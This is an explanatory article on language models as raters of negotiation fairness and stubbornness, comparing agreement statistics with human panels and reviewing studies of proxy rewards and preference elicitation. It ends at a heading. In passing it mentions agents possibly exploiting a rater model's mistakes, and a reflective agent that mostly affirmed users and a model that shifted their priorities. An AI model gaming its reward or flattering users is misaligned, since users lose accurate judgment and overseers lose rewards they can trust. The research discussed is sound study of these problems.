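# Language models as raters of fairness and stubbornness in negotiation, compared with human panels

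## What it means for a model to stand in for a panel of people

A negotiation transcript shows the final price and the order of the offers, but researchers need someone to judge whether a negotiator behaved fairly, stubbornly or honestly. People disagree on such questions, so researchers usually ask a panel of several people and average their answers. Many now ask a language model the same questions and treat its answers as they would have treated the panel's. How far this is justified depends on what the model's answers should match and how researchers measure the match.

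In an invented sale, a seller asks €200 for a used bicycle. The buyer offers €140, then offers €160 and points out that the tyres are worn. The buyer next offers €170 in cash with collection the same day, and then €180. The seller answers each offer by repeating the price of €200, and after the fourth repetition the buyer pays it.

One reader will think the seller was stubborn, because the buyer made three concessions, gave reasons, and got nothing in return. Another will call the seller firm, because the seller knew the price and stuck to it. Bertrand Russell joked about this choice of words on BBC radio in 1948: "I am firm, you are obstinate, he is a pig-headed fool." If similar bicycles sell for €200, the outcome was also fair, whatever readers think of the seller's manner.

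Stubbornness and fairness are fuzzy normative properties, meaning evaluative qualities that people recognise but have not agreed how to define exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* discusses related terms such as "selfish", "tactful" and "open-minded", and contrasts them with thin terms such as "right" and "bad". A rule for stubbornness, such as "no concession in four rounds", would also count a seller as stubborn if they had opened at the lowest price they could accept. Researchers therefore tend to ask people to judge these qualities. A human panel is a group of people who each rate the same items, and researchers usually summarise their ratings by the average or the majority. A synthetic rater is a language model that rates or chooses in place of a person.

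A human panel and a model rater both produce stated preferences, which are what people say they prefer or judge when asked, rather than what their real choices reveal. A reader who rates a seller "very stubborn" on a form might still buy from that seller next week. Even if the model's ratings matched the panel's perfectly, they might not predict how people would act.

Language models are attractive substitutes for human panels mostly because they are cheaper and faster. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, describe model-generated answers as cheap and nearly instantaneous, though they hold that research meant to confirm a hypothesis should correct them statistically with a sample of human answers. In Contreras (2026), *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, 151 people, paid US$2.50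 a session, supplied 906 ratings of 300 written answers, while three language models covered all 2,500 answers. At the same rate of about three ratings per answer, people would have needed some 1,260 sessions to cover them all, for a little over $3,100. A funded laboratory can afford that, but no panel could keep up with training. An agent that learns by trial and error may play many thousands of practice negotiations, and each must be rated quickly enough for the next round to start.

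### Three things a rating might have to match

Suppose a synthetic rater scores the bicycle seller's stubbornness as 6 out of 7. Whether that is a good rating depends on whose judgment it replaces.

A model's rating may also stand in for the rating one particular user would give. Someone who asks a bargaining agent not to be stubborn has their own idea of what counts as stubborn, perhaps an unusual one, and the model's rating is right only if it matches that idea. If the user thinks that holding a fair price is never stubborn, then a stubbornness rating of 6 for doing so is wrong, even if a hundred other readers would have given it.

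More often, the model is meant to match a panel's average rating. A researcher comparing thousands of transcripts needs a standard that does not depend on one reader's temperament, and the average provides it. An unusual rating from the model is then an error by definition, because it is far from the average.

The third possible target is what the negotiators themselves felt. The buyer may have left annoyed, or relieved to have dealt with someone straightforward, and knows things that are not in the transcript, such as having been ready to pay €220. Only the buyer's own report can serve as the standard for how the buyer felt. A panel of outside readers, like the model, can only infer this from the transcript, and the panel may be less accurate than the model.

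### Measures of agreement

Researchers report how closely a model's ratings match a panel's in several ways, and a model can do well on one measure and badly on another. If a panel's average stubbornness scores for five sellers are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a seven-point scale, and a model gives the same sellers 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, the two sets of scores correlate perfectly, but each of the model's scores is two points higher than the panel's.

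The Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line when plotted against each other. Spearman's version does the same with ranks. The Pearson correlation in this example is exactly 1, even though the model scores every seller two points higher than the panel does. The mean offset, which is the average of the model's score minus the panel's, is therefore +2. If a researcher counts any seller who scores 5 or above as stubborn, one of the five sellers is stubborn by the panel's scores and three are by the model's.

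A constant offset between model and human scores does not change how systems rank. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for language models, three synthetic raters scored 0.21 points below three human raters on average, but this did not affect the ranking because the same raters scored every system. The average error on a single item, ignoring direction, was 0.69 points, so adding 0.21 to every score would have left most of the error in place.

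The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in a set of ratings that comes from real differences between the items. Of its two main forms, the consistency form ignores constant differences between raters, so it equals 1 for the five sellers. The absolute-agreement form counts those differences as error. With a variance of 2.5 between sellers and 2 between the two raters, it equals 2.5/(2.5 + 2) = 0.56. Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018), in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, base the choice between the forms on how the ratings will be used. Consistency is enough for picking the top and bottom of a ranking, but a fixed cut-off requires absolute agreement.

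Yes-or-no labels need a different measure, because two raters will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which two obstetricians sort 20 fetal heart traces into normal and abnormal and agree on 17, or 85%. One calls 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%. If they labeled traces at random at those rates, they would agree on average on 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 52% of them. Kappa is their agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, or (0.85 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.69.

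Correcting for chance agreement matters most when the quality is rare. If a panel finds one seller in ten stubborn, a model that answers "not stubborn" every time agrees with the panel on 90% of the transcripts, but its kappa is zero. Krippendorff's alpha, another common measure, makes a similar correction and also works for graded scales and larger groups of raters.

### The arithmetic of noisy panels

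Whether a correlation of 0.50 between a model and a panel is poor depends on how well a single person's ratings correlate with the panel's. That can be estimated from how strongly any two people agree.

Let the correlation between any two raters be 0.25. One can then think of each rating as one quarter shared judgment and three quarters personal deviation, measured in variance. Averaging five raters leaves the shared part at 0.25 and shrinks the personal part to a fifth of 0.75, which is 0.15, provided the deviations are independent. The shared part now makes up 0.25/(0.25 + 0.15) = 0.63 of the variance. This is the reliability of the average, the correlation one would expect between it and the average of five fresh raters. The general rule is the Spearman–Brown formula, for k raters who correlate r with one another:

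reliability = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

With five raters at 0.25 that gives 5(0.25)/(1 + 4(0.25)) = 0.63 again.

A second formula gives the reliability ceiling, the highest correlation one can expect between two noisy measures even when both track the same thing perfectly underneath:

ceiling = √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

A single person's ratings have a reliability of 0.25 and the average of five others has a reliability of 0.63, so a typical human rater correlates only about √(0.25 × 0.63) = 0.40 with the rest of the panel. A model that captured the shared judgment exactly, with no noise, would correlate with that average at √0.63 = 0.79 at most.

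| People averaged | Reliability of their average | Correlation with the average of five others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| 27 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| no limit | 1.00 | 0.79 |

So a model with a correlation of 0.50 does better than a typical single rater and about as well as two raters averaged. Dividing 0.50 by the ceiling of 0.79 gives an estimated correlation of 0.63 with the noise-free consensus, so the model accounts for only about 40% of the variation in that consensus.

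Real panels behave much like this. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 trained raters scored 140 samples of second-language speech. Pairs of raters correlated at about 0.40, a single rater correlated at about 0.6 with the consensus, and the 80-person average had a reliability near 0.98. The figure of 0.25 is not unusually pessimistic. For the semantic ratings in *SCRIBE* (2026), a reliability of 0.90 would take 25 to 29 people per item when the raters see the items in context. The formula gives about the same number for raters who correlate at about 0.25.

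A panel's average rating can be highly reliable without consensus among the raters, but the two are easily confused. Kramer and colleagues note that the average of 80 raters has a reliability of 0.90 even if their ratings correlate at only 0.10. That average is stable even though any two of the raters would disagree about most of the items.

*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) turns the comparison in the table into a measure called rater equivalence, which is roughly the number of people whose combined judgment does as well as the machine's. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a test in which 36 participants rated how well ten kinds of advertisement would fit at 31 points in chatbot answers. OpenAI's GPT-5 correlated more strongly with the average of the other participants than 29 of the 36 individuals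 did, but its rater equivalence was about two. A reader who saw only the first result would think much too highly of the model. Averaging several models helped little, perhaps because models make similar mistakes, whereas adding people helped a good deal.

By the same arithmetic, a model can agree with human raters more than they agree among themselves. When raters correlate at 0.25 with one another, a noise-free model could reach √0.25 = 0.50 with one of them at a time and 0.79 with the average of five. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) makes the common assumption that this can't be expected, and so treats agreement among people as the practical ceiling for a synthetic rater. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) object in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* that scoring the model against a pooled label and people against one another favors the model. The fair comparison scores each person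 against the average of the others.

### What the ceiling leaves out

When a model correlates poorly with human ratings, the ceiling helps show how much of the problem is the model and how much is noise in the ratings. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, estimates the ceiling for collections in which some items have more ratings, or more disputed ones, than others. The method estimates the noise in each item's average from the spread of its ratings, subtracts the typical noise from the total variance of the averages, and takes the square root of the share that remains. Cumlin applied it to a program that predicts how people rate the quality of recorded speech. Over all recordings, the program's correlation with listeners was 0.87, against a ceiling of 0.95. On recordings with bursts of distortion, the correlation fell to 0.39 and the ceiling to 0.70. Noise in the listeners' ratings therefore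 explains part of the drop, but the program reached only 56% of the ceiling on those recordings, compared with 92% overall, so most of the drop was due to the program.

All of this assumes that the model and the panel judge the same thing. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found a case in which they did not. Three experts and five crowd workers had rated the same 1,600 summaries of news articles. Ratings by the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 correlated at 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowd's. Unreliable panels don't explain the gap, because both were reliable (0.79 and 0.83 for ratings of coherence) and the highest correlation a model could be expected to reach was around 0.9 with either. Each crowd worker's ratings also correlated at about 0.62 with those of the rest of the crowd, so the crowd was consistently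 judging something different from what the experts judged. The experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the model did. This evidence comes from one collection of summaries, and the two panels followed different procedures, since the experts saw one another's scores before a second round. It is still enough to show that a claim that a model "agrees with humans" is incomplete unless it specifies which humans.

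The formulas treat the personal part of each rating as noise, which may not always be right. Resnick and colleagues separate tasks with an objective answer, where disagreement is error, from subjective ones, where each rater's answer may be valid. Identifying a tumour on a scan is clearly the first kind of task, but a study of faces by Kramer and colleagues suggests that rating the bicycle seller may not be. In that study, 60 students each rated 200 photographs twice on a single trait. For how masculine or feminine a face looked, the same student's two rounds correlated at 0.87 and different students' ratings at 0.79, so nearly everything stable in the ratings was shared. For dominance, a trait much closer to stubbornness, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.37, so a good part of the disagreement came from personal standards that the students applied consistently.

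Those two figures give a rough estimate of how much correlation a model loses by ignoring differences between individual raters. A model that had perfectly learned the shared standard for dominance would correlate at about √0.37 = 0.61 with a single rating from one of these students. A model that had learned that student's own standard could reach √0.62 = 0.79, or somewhat less if the students repeated some of their first answers from memory.

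## Training a negotiator to be stubborn or versatile from one user's examples

In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained a bargaining agent for one user by having a language model judge whether the agent behaved as that user had asked. Their motivating example is a salary negotiation. A mother fighting for a livable wage may want her agent to be stubborn, while a new employee who hopes to get on well with the company may prefer a more versatile one.

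In reinforcement learning, a program tries out behaviour, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. Programmers can write a formula for the reward, which is easy if the goal is to win points but hard if the goal is to be "versatile". Alternatively, people can label large numbers of examples, but they have to label more for each user who wants something different. Kwon and colleagues instead used a language model's judgement of the program's behaviour as the reward, which is called a proxy reward. Their model was a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, which was far weaker than current models, but the method works the same way with any of them.

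### One round of training

The main experiment used Deal or No Deal, a bargaining task from 2017 in which two agents, Alice and Bob, divide books, hats and balls. Each item has a private value to each agent, and neither can win more than 10 points. If they fail to agree, both get nothing. They exchange coded moves (propose, insist, agree, disagree, end) rather than sentences. Alice first learned to imitate human negotiators from records of their negotiations, then trained on 250 sets of items and values against a Bob that stayed fixed.

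Before training, GPT-3 needs three examples of what the user wants. Each consists of a finished negotiation, the question whether Alice showed the desired style, and a yes or no with a short reason. A round of training then goes like this:

1. Alice and Bob negotiate, and a small program turns the record into text.
2. The program builds a prompt from four parts: a description of the task, the three examples, the record of the new negotiation, and a question such as "Is Alice a stubborn negotiator?"
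3. GPT-3 answers. Another small program looks for "Yes" or "No" in the answer and converts it to 1 or 0. If it finds neither, it skips that negotiation.
4. The 1 or 0 becomes Alice's reward. The training algorithm adjusts Alice accordingly, and the next negotiation begins.

The user provides examples only at the start, and GPT-3 judges every negotiation after that. Alice's points affect the reward only if the negotiating style depends on them.

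### Four styles and the rules behind them

Kwon and colleagues defined each of four negotiating styles by a one-line rule so that they could check GPT-3's judgments against known answers. GPT-3 was given the three explained examples but not the rules. The table lists each rule and describes how the agents trained on GPT-3's judgments negotiated.

| Style | Rule | Alice's average lead over Bob (points) | Share of Alice's moves that were distinct | Negotiations ending in agreement |
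|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versatile | Alice never makes the same proposal twice | +0.17 | 99% | 98% |
| Push-over | Alice gets fewer points than Bob | −2.95 | 82% | 100% |
| Competitive | Alice gets more points than Bob | +2.92 | 74% | 88% |
| Stubborn | Alice repeatedly makes the same proposal | +1.36 | 52% | 82% |

The styles were clearly different. The stubborn agent repeated itself most and had the highest share of negotiations end without a deal, nearly one in five. In one published sample, Alice asks for the only hat and a ball four times in a row, while Bob keeps asking for the hat. Alice then gives up the ball, but Bob still refuses, and both end with nothing. The rule for stubbornness rewards repetition whether or not it leads to a deal, but the mother in the salary example presumably wants an agent that holds out until the company gives in.

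By these rules, the bicycle seller who repeated €200 four times was stubborn, and the buyer, who never made the same offer twice, was versatile. Whether €200 was a fair price makes no difference. The rules give vague qualities exact definitions, which makes it possible to score GPT-3 but leaves out most of what readers of the bicycle sale would argue about.

GPT-3 labelled 90% of the negotiations correctly according to the rules during training, averaged over the four styles. A small neural network trained from scratch by supervised learning on the same three examples labelled 50% correctly. Agents trained on GPT-3's labels then followed the rule 80% of the time, compared with 33% for agents trained on the network's labels. Agents trained directly on the rules reached 84%, so GPT-3's mistakes made little difference. The network needed hundreds more labelled examples to match GPT-3's labelling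 accuracy.

Labelling accuracy was misleading for the versatile style. GPT-3 and the network scored about the same, but agents trained on the network's labels were much less versatile than those trained on GPT-3's. Around 70% of the negotiations in that test were not versatile, so the network could answer "no" 96% of the time and still be reasonably accurate. Those answers were nearly useless as a reward, because an agent that almost always receives 0 has almost nothing to learn from.

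### How much the explanations gave away

GPT-3's prompt did not include the rules, but it included explanations that came close to stating them. In the published prompt for "stubborn", the explanation for the positive example is that Alice "repeatedly suggested the same proposal", which is almost word for word the rule. The negative example uses the same phrase with a "not" in it. The small network received no explanations because it could not take text as input, so the comparison favors GPT-3, which had information that the network lacked.

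When Kwon and colleagues varied the prompt, changes to the explanations affected accuracy most. With the original prompt, GPT-3 correctly labelled 97% of the negotiations as stubborn or not. Replacing "stubborn" with "headstrong", "obstinate" or the rare "froward" gave 91% on average, and using other example negotiations gave 93%. Changing the explanations, or leaving them out, lowered the average to 79%.

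Rewording had little effect, so a user who writes "obstinate" instead of "stubborn" will get much the same agent. This also suggests that GPT-3 mostly applied the explanation and drew little on the meaning of the word. A rater who used the ordinary meanings should treat "obstinate" differently from the approving "firm" in Russell's joke. But all three replacement words were disapproving, so the experiment cannot show whether "firm" would have changed the labels.

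Results were similar in the Ultimatum Game, a simpler setting in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Kwon and colleagues trained agents to reject offers as various imagined users would, for example whenever their share fell below 30% or below 60%. With ten unexplained examples, GPT-3 and a small network labelled about equally well. With a single explained example, only GPT-3 stayed accurate, but the explanation in the 30% case included the cut-off for a $10 pot, since it stated that $0.22 is less than $3. Removing the explanation lowered GPT-3's labelling accuracy with one example by about 32 percentage points.

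The method is still just as useful, since a user who can explain what they want in one sentence should be able to rely on that sentence. But the 97% means only that GPT-3 could apply a stated criterion to new negotiations, which is easier than sharing a person's sense of when holding out becomes stubborn.

### Terms that need no examples

For well-known concepts, Kwon and colleagues tried giving GPT-3 no examples. They used four textbook games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, in which two players each choose one of two actions. GPT-3 had to pick the outcomes that satisfied a named criterion: greatest total welfare, equality, Rawlsian fairness (the worse-off player gets as much as possible) or Pareto-optimality (no one can gain without someone else losing).

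In this version of Chicken, the players can get 2 points each, 3 for one and 1 for the other, or nothing each. Only the outcome with 2 points each meets the Rawlsian fairness criterion. That outcome and the one where both get nothing meet the equality criterion. Every outcome except the one where both get nothing is Pareto-optimal.

GPT-3 identified the right outcomes 61% of the time on average when the prompt named the criterion, compared with 19% when it didn't. An answer with even one wrong outcome counted as a failure. Agents trained on these answers were right more often, because an agent needs to find only one acceptable outcome. They were always right for total welfare and equality, and right 75% of the time for the other two criteria. Naming the criterion improved GPT-3's labels by 48 percentage points when the payoffs were in their usual places and by 36 when the researchers shuffled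 them. Kwon and colleagues suspect that GPT-3's training data included the standard versions of these games.

The prompt also made GPT-3 define each criterion before applying it. GPT-3 defined three correctly but got Rawlsian fairness partly wrong, defining it as the least a player could get if the other player maximised their own reward. This is closer to a standard idea in game theory, the amount a player can secure against any opponent. In Chicken, a player can secure only 1 point, while the Rawlsian outcome gives both players 2. Someone training an agent to be "fair in Rawls's sense" could therefore have trained it on a different concept, and a plausible answer from the model would not have revealed the error.

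### The pilot with ten users

So far the correct answers came from rules the researchers wrote. In a pilot study, Kwon and colleagues let ten people each choose a style for their agent. Participants could pick one of the four style names, without learning the rules behind them, or invent their own. Two chose "versatile", four chose accommodating styles such as "polite", "considerate" or "push-over", and four chose tougher ones such as "stubborn", "competitive" or "ambitious".

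Each participant looked through ten sample negotiations by an agent trained only to win points. They picked three, labeled each yes or no for whether Alice showed their chosen style, and explained why. The researchers put these examples into GPT-3's prompt and trained an agent on its verdicts. They then reversed the labels and trained another agent, which should have learned the opposite style. Both agents took part in ten test negotiations, and the participant rated how well each matched the style, from 1 (least) to 5 (most). The agent trained on the correct labels averaged 3.72 and the one trained on reversed labels 1.56, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

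The result shows that the user's examples steer the agent. This matters because there was no rule for what counted as "polite" or "ambitious", and the users themselves judged whether the agents behaved as they wanted. Three examples and a few sentences from each user changed the agents' behaviour in a way the users could recognise.

The comparison was an easy one, though, because an agent trained to be the opposite of polite will look bad to anyone who asked for politeness. Much of the gap comes from the reversed agent, which scored 1.44 points below the middle of the scale, while the intended agent scored only 0.72 above it. A harder test would compare the user's agent with one trained on someone else's examples of the same style, or on the word "polite" alone. If users rated all of these equally, the examples would have conveyed the common meaning of the word and nothing specific to the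 user.

The pilot also did not measure how well GPT-3 agreed with the participants. Ten participants each rated two agents in ten negotiations per agent, for a total of 200 ratings. GPT-3 could have judged the same transcripts, but Kwon and colleagues report no such comparison. Even with so few people, it would have been informative, because an agent that GPT-3 judges favorably but its user rates as mediocre may have learned to exploit the model's mistakes. The study's high accuracy figures measure agreement with written rules rather than with the participants, who rated the finished agents.

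### Models that interview the user

Picking and explaining examples takes effort, and the user may not think of the cases that matter. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025; first circulated in 2023) had the model ask the user questions instead, a method they call generative active task elicitation. OpenAI's GPT-4 interviewed a person for up to five minutes in one of three ways: it invented borderline cases for them to judge, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open-ended ones. GPT-4 then used the transcript to predict the person's answers to new cases.

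The experiments involved 388 participants and three topics: which news articles people would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses are well formed. Some participants wrote a description of their preferences instead of being interviewed, and for the news articles others labelled examples. Li and colleagues scored each prediction by the probability GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answer. If GPT-4 put the chance of a "yes" at 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. Li and colleagues also rewarded learning quickly within the five minutes.

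Open-ended interviews did better than the alternatives for news articles and email addresses. The bread scenarios were the only moral subject and the closest of the three to judging a negotiator's fairness. On those, the interviews only matched what people wrote unaided, though with 20 to 30 participants per method, the experiment could have missed a modest advantage. Participants found the interviews no more demanding than writing a description, and often less so.

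Li and colleagues chose probabilities partly because, in early trials, GPT-4 sometimes gave the same yes-or-no answer to every test case. A proxy reward like the one Kwon and colleagues used would then be useless, because every negotiation would earn the same reward. Kwon and colleagues had listed the restriction to yes-or-no rewards as a limitation and proposed using the model's probabilities instead.

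*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) later trained a model to interview users better by rewarding questions that led to good personalised answers. After two rounds of training, the model's answers beat the original model's on 72% of tasks. But a language model simulated the users it interviewed, so the result is only weak evidence of how well it would draw out a real user's wishes.

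### Reflective dialogue

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) doubt the assumption behind interviews that people know what they want once someone asks the right question. They start from psychology research suggesting that people often form their preferences while thinking about a new situation. Their system therefore tries to help users work out what they mean by a word such as "respectful" before it judges anything on their behalf.

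The system sorts examples of an agent's behaviour into groups of similar ones and shows the user a typical example from each. The user explains whether the agent was respectful. A language model then guesses which features the user is relying on, suggests others they might consider, and prompts the user to respond. If this changes the user's mind, they can revise their earlier comments.

Next, the system looks for cases that the model finds hard to call. For each remaining example it takes the model's probabilities for "respectful" and "disrespectful" and computes

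uncertainty = 1 − |p(respectful) − p(disrespectful)|

Label probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give an uncertainty of 0.90, while 0.95 and 0.05 give 0.10. The user explains the most uncertain example, and this explanation is added to the conversation. The whole conversation is then the prompt for judging new behaviour, and the more probable label is the reward.

Thirty people, students and others, were recruited at the University of Waterloo for two studies that used OpenAI's GPT-3.5. In the larger study, 21 people judged whether an agent was respectful as it gathered apples in a small grid world where each of four agents owned an orchard. In the other, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do when every option would harm someone. After the reflective dialogue, each participant labelled 50 new scenarios, 20 of which were used for testing. The baseline, adapted from Kwon and colleagues'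 method, used examples with explanations but no dialogue.

For respectfulness, the dialogue raised accuracy from 59% to 68%, on a measure where always giving the same answer scores 50%. For the car, it raised accuracy from 53% to 65%, but with only nine people, the gain could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 27 percentage points. Despite these gains, a reward that is wrong in about a third of cases is still a poor guide to what someone wants.

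The participants also disagreed about what "respectful" meant. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for many raters, was only 0.34. They used twelve different features between them, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard or picked up rubbish before apples. One person used a single feature, three used seven each, and only one pair of participants used the same set. A small network trained on everyone's labels together scored 48%, no better than guessing, while networks trained on one person's 30 labels averaged 59%. Blair and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflected differences in people's values and was not just noise. The individual networks' results support this to some degree, but nobody labelled the same scenario twice, so the study cannot measure how much of the disagreement came from inconsistent labelling, as Kramer and colleagues could with their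 face ratings.

In the car study, people agreed more (kappa 0.46), and networks trained on 30 plain labels from one person reached 79% accuracy, compared with 65% from the dialogue. At the pace participants kept, 30 labels would take about seven minutes, while the dialogue took more than eighteen. For respectfulness, the dialogue was more accurate but took about sixteen minutes, compared with eight for labelling. The dialogue had already familiarised people with the scenarios, which probably sped up their labelling, but needing fewer examples did not save the user time.

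### When the interview changes the answer

Participants in Blair and colleagues' studies all labelled their test scenarios after the dialogue, and several changed their definition of respect when the model suggested features they had not thought of. If a suggestion led someone to care about rubbish, their later labels would reflect that, and a model with the dialogue in its prompt would predict them more easily. Part of the gain may therefore come from people moving toward the model's description of them. Whether this is a flaw depends on whether the preference before or after the dialogue should count. Someone who has thought harder about respect may understand better what they want, but they may also have picked up an idea they would never have had otherwise.

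Li and colleagues looked for such an effect and found little. People who had talked to GPT-4 said "yes" to each test question about as often as those who had not. But this comparison between groups would miss changes that went in different directions for different people.

In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people discussed a conflict between values with a model whose instructions named no values and forbade it to recommend an action. The conversation still temporarily shifted their priorities toward personal concerns. An interview about how hard to bargain could plausibly do the same.

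A model may also fail to challenge what the user says. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examined a conversational agent that was meant to help people reflect and was told not to "automatically validate everything the user says". After participants took a position, the agent affirmed it 42 times as often as it challenged it. A user who began with a half-formed idea of stubbornness would probably leave such a conversation more confident in that idea, whether or not it matched what they wanted.

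### Predicting one person's judgments in 2026

A newer study, *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), includes the control that the ten-user pilot lacked. In it, 32 trained annotators compared pairs of chatbot answers and chose one or "neutral". Some judged which answer was more helpful, some judged which was less harmful, and ten did both, for 4,200 judgments in all. Annotators also watched replays of their own sessions and explained their choices aloud. The researchers then gave a model up to eight of a person's earlier judgments and asked it to predict new ones.

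The model predicted a person's judgments better from their own examples than from other annotators' examples, by 2.8 percentage points for harmlessness and 4.4 for helpfulness, so it was learning something about the individual. Adding the person's own explanations helped most, as it had for "stubborn". Records of clicks and reading times usually made the predictions worse. With the recommended set-up of eight explained examples, the model correctly predicted 58% of a person's harmlessness judgments, up from 48% with no examples, and 56% of their helpfulness judgments, up from 50%.

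But the method did not reliably beat always guessing that person's most frequent answer. When an annotator disagreed with the majority, which is where individual prediction matters most, the model was right only about 36% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among three options. The models dated from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so current ones may do better. Nobody judged the same pair twice, so there is no way to tell how predictable the annotators were.

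Adding examples from a user may not be enough to make a model judge as that user would. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) reports that models were unreliable at predicting users' satisfaction with a personalised research tool, whether they were given no examples, three or six. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports rank correlations of only about 0.3 between human ratings of personalised answers and the ratings of stronger model judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Reward models trained for the purpose did no better. The human raters agreed only moderately among themselves, which limits how high the correlations could be, and their pooled ratings may differ from those the user would have given.

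A model can agree with people more closely when the user's criteria are written down. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a model and human annotators scored 2,830 pairs of answers against rubrics describing what a particular user wanted, and they preferred the same answer in 97.5% of pairs. The pairs were easy, since people gave the better answers an average of 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the worse ones 0.12. Still, the contrast with the 0.3 correlations fits the GPT-3 results for "stubborn", where the model did best when the explanation already stated what the user meant.

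## Crowd workers and GPT-4 scoring the same social conversations

*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), the first broad test of a language model as a rater of social conversations, had paid online workers and OpenAI's GPT-4 score how each character did in role-played bargaining, persuasion and cooperation. GPT-4 also agreed with people best where the criterion was written down.

Every conversation starts from a scenario, two invented characters and a private goal for each. In one scenario, a seller is asking $100 for an antique chair. The buyer's goal is to pay $80, and the seller's is to get $90. In another, a character wants a romantic partner to stop texting during video calls. The characters alternate speaking, gesturing or acting for up to 20 turns, and either can walk away. GPT-4 wrote most of the 90 scenarios and 40 characters, and the researchers corrected them. Language models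 played most of the roles, and people played the rest.

Raters then score each character on seven dimensions, which don't include fairness or stubbornness. The closest are "social rules", which covers rudeness as well as crime, and "relationship", which measures whether the two characters end up on better or worse terms. Stubbornness can raise a character's score for goal completion. On a set of especially hard tasks, human players got higher goal scores than GPT-4. They held to their goals more and often opened a negotiation well below the price they were willing to pay, while GPT-4 sometimes opened at its target price and ended up paying more.

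### The workers, the questions and the results

Zhou and colleagues sampled about 200 conversations (222 in their detailed count), 42 of which had at least one human player. They recruited raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and accepted 43 of 235 candidates after a paid qualifying task. They rejected workers whose scores correlated poorly with the researchers' own, so the panel was closer to trained raters than to the general public.

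Two workers rated each conversation without knowing whether a model or a person had played a character. They scored both characters on seven questions, each with an 11-point scale, and gave a reason for every score. GPT-4 answered the same questions and also gave reasons. The table compares its scores with the workers' average.

| Dimension | What raters judged | Scale | Agreement among workers (kappa) | GPT-4's correlation with workers, models playing | The same, people playing |
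|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | How far the character achieved its private goal | 0 to 10 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial and material benefits | What the character gained or lost | −5 to 5 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship | Whether the relationship improved or suffered | −5 to 5 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | Whether the behaviour was natural and in character | 0 to 10 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
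| Knowledge | Whether the character learned something new and important | 0 to 10 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Social rules | Breaches of norms or laws | −10 to 0 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Secrets | Whether the character kept its secrets | −10 to 0 | 0.95 | 0.22 | none |

The workers' kappa across all dimensions was 0.503, which Zhou and colleagues call moderate. They calculated it after merging each 11-point scale into five bands. Their version of kappa assumes that raters answering at random would use all five bands equally and so agree 20% of the time. The kappa of 0.38 for goals therefore means that two workers chose the same band about half the time (0.38 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.50). They did so only a third of the time for relationship.

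The average of two people's scores is a noisy standard. Under the ceiling formula, we would expect a correlation of 0.71 only if the workers' average had a reliability of at least 0.71² = 0.50, which requires the scores of any two workers to correlate at 0.34 or more. Zhou and colleagues report kappas but no correlations between workers, so we can't tell how much of the gap between 0.71 and a perfect correlation came from GPT-4's error and how much came from noise in the workers' scores.

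GPT-4 agreed less with the workers on most dimensions when people played the characters than when models did. Zhou and colleagues write that the correlations dropped on everything except goals, but the correlation they report for social rules rose. The 42 conversations contain at most 84 human-played characters, and with so few, only the drop for financial benefits is clearly larger than chance would produce. No correlation can be calculated for secrets because GPT-4 gave every human player the same score, the maximum of zero. Zhou and colleagues recommend GPT-4 "with some caution" as a substitute for human raters on some dimensions when models play, and only on goals when people play.

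About three-quarters of GPT-4's scores were within one standard deviation of the workers' average. When the gap was larger, GPT-4 usually gave the higher score. For example, it gave Meta's Llama-2 an average of 8.10 for believability, while the workers gave it 4.28, though the two averages come from somewhat different sets of conversations. But on the hard tasks, GPT-4 gave people who had played against it a lower score for goals than the workers did (5.95 versus 6.53).

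### Why goals are easier to judge than norms

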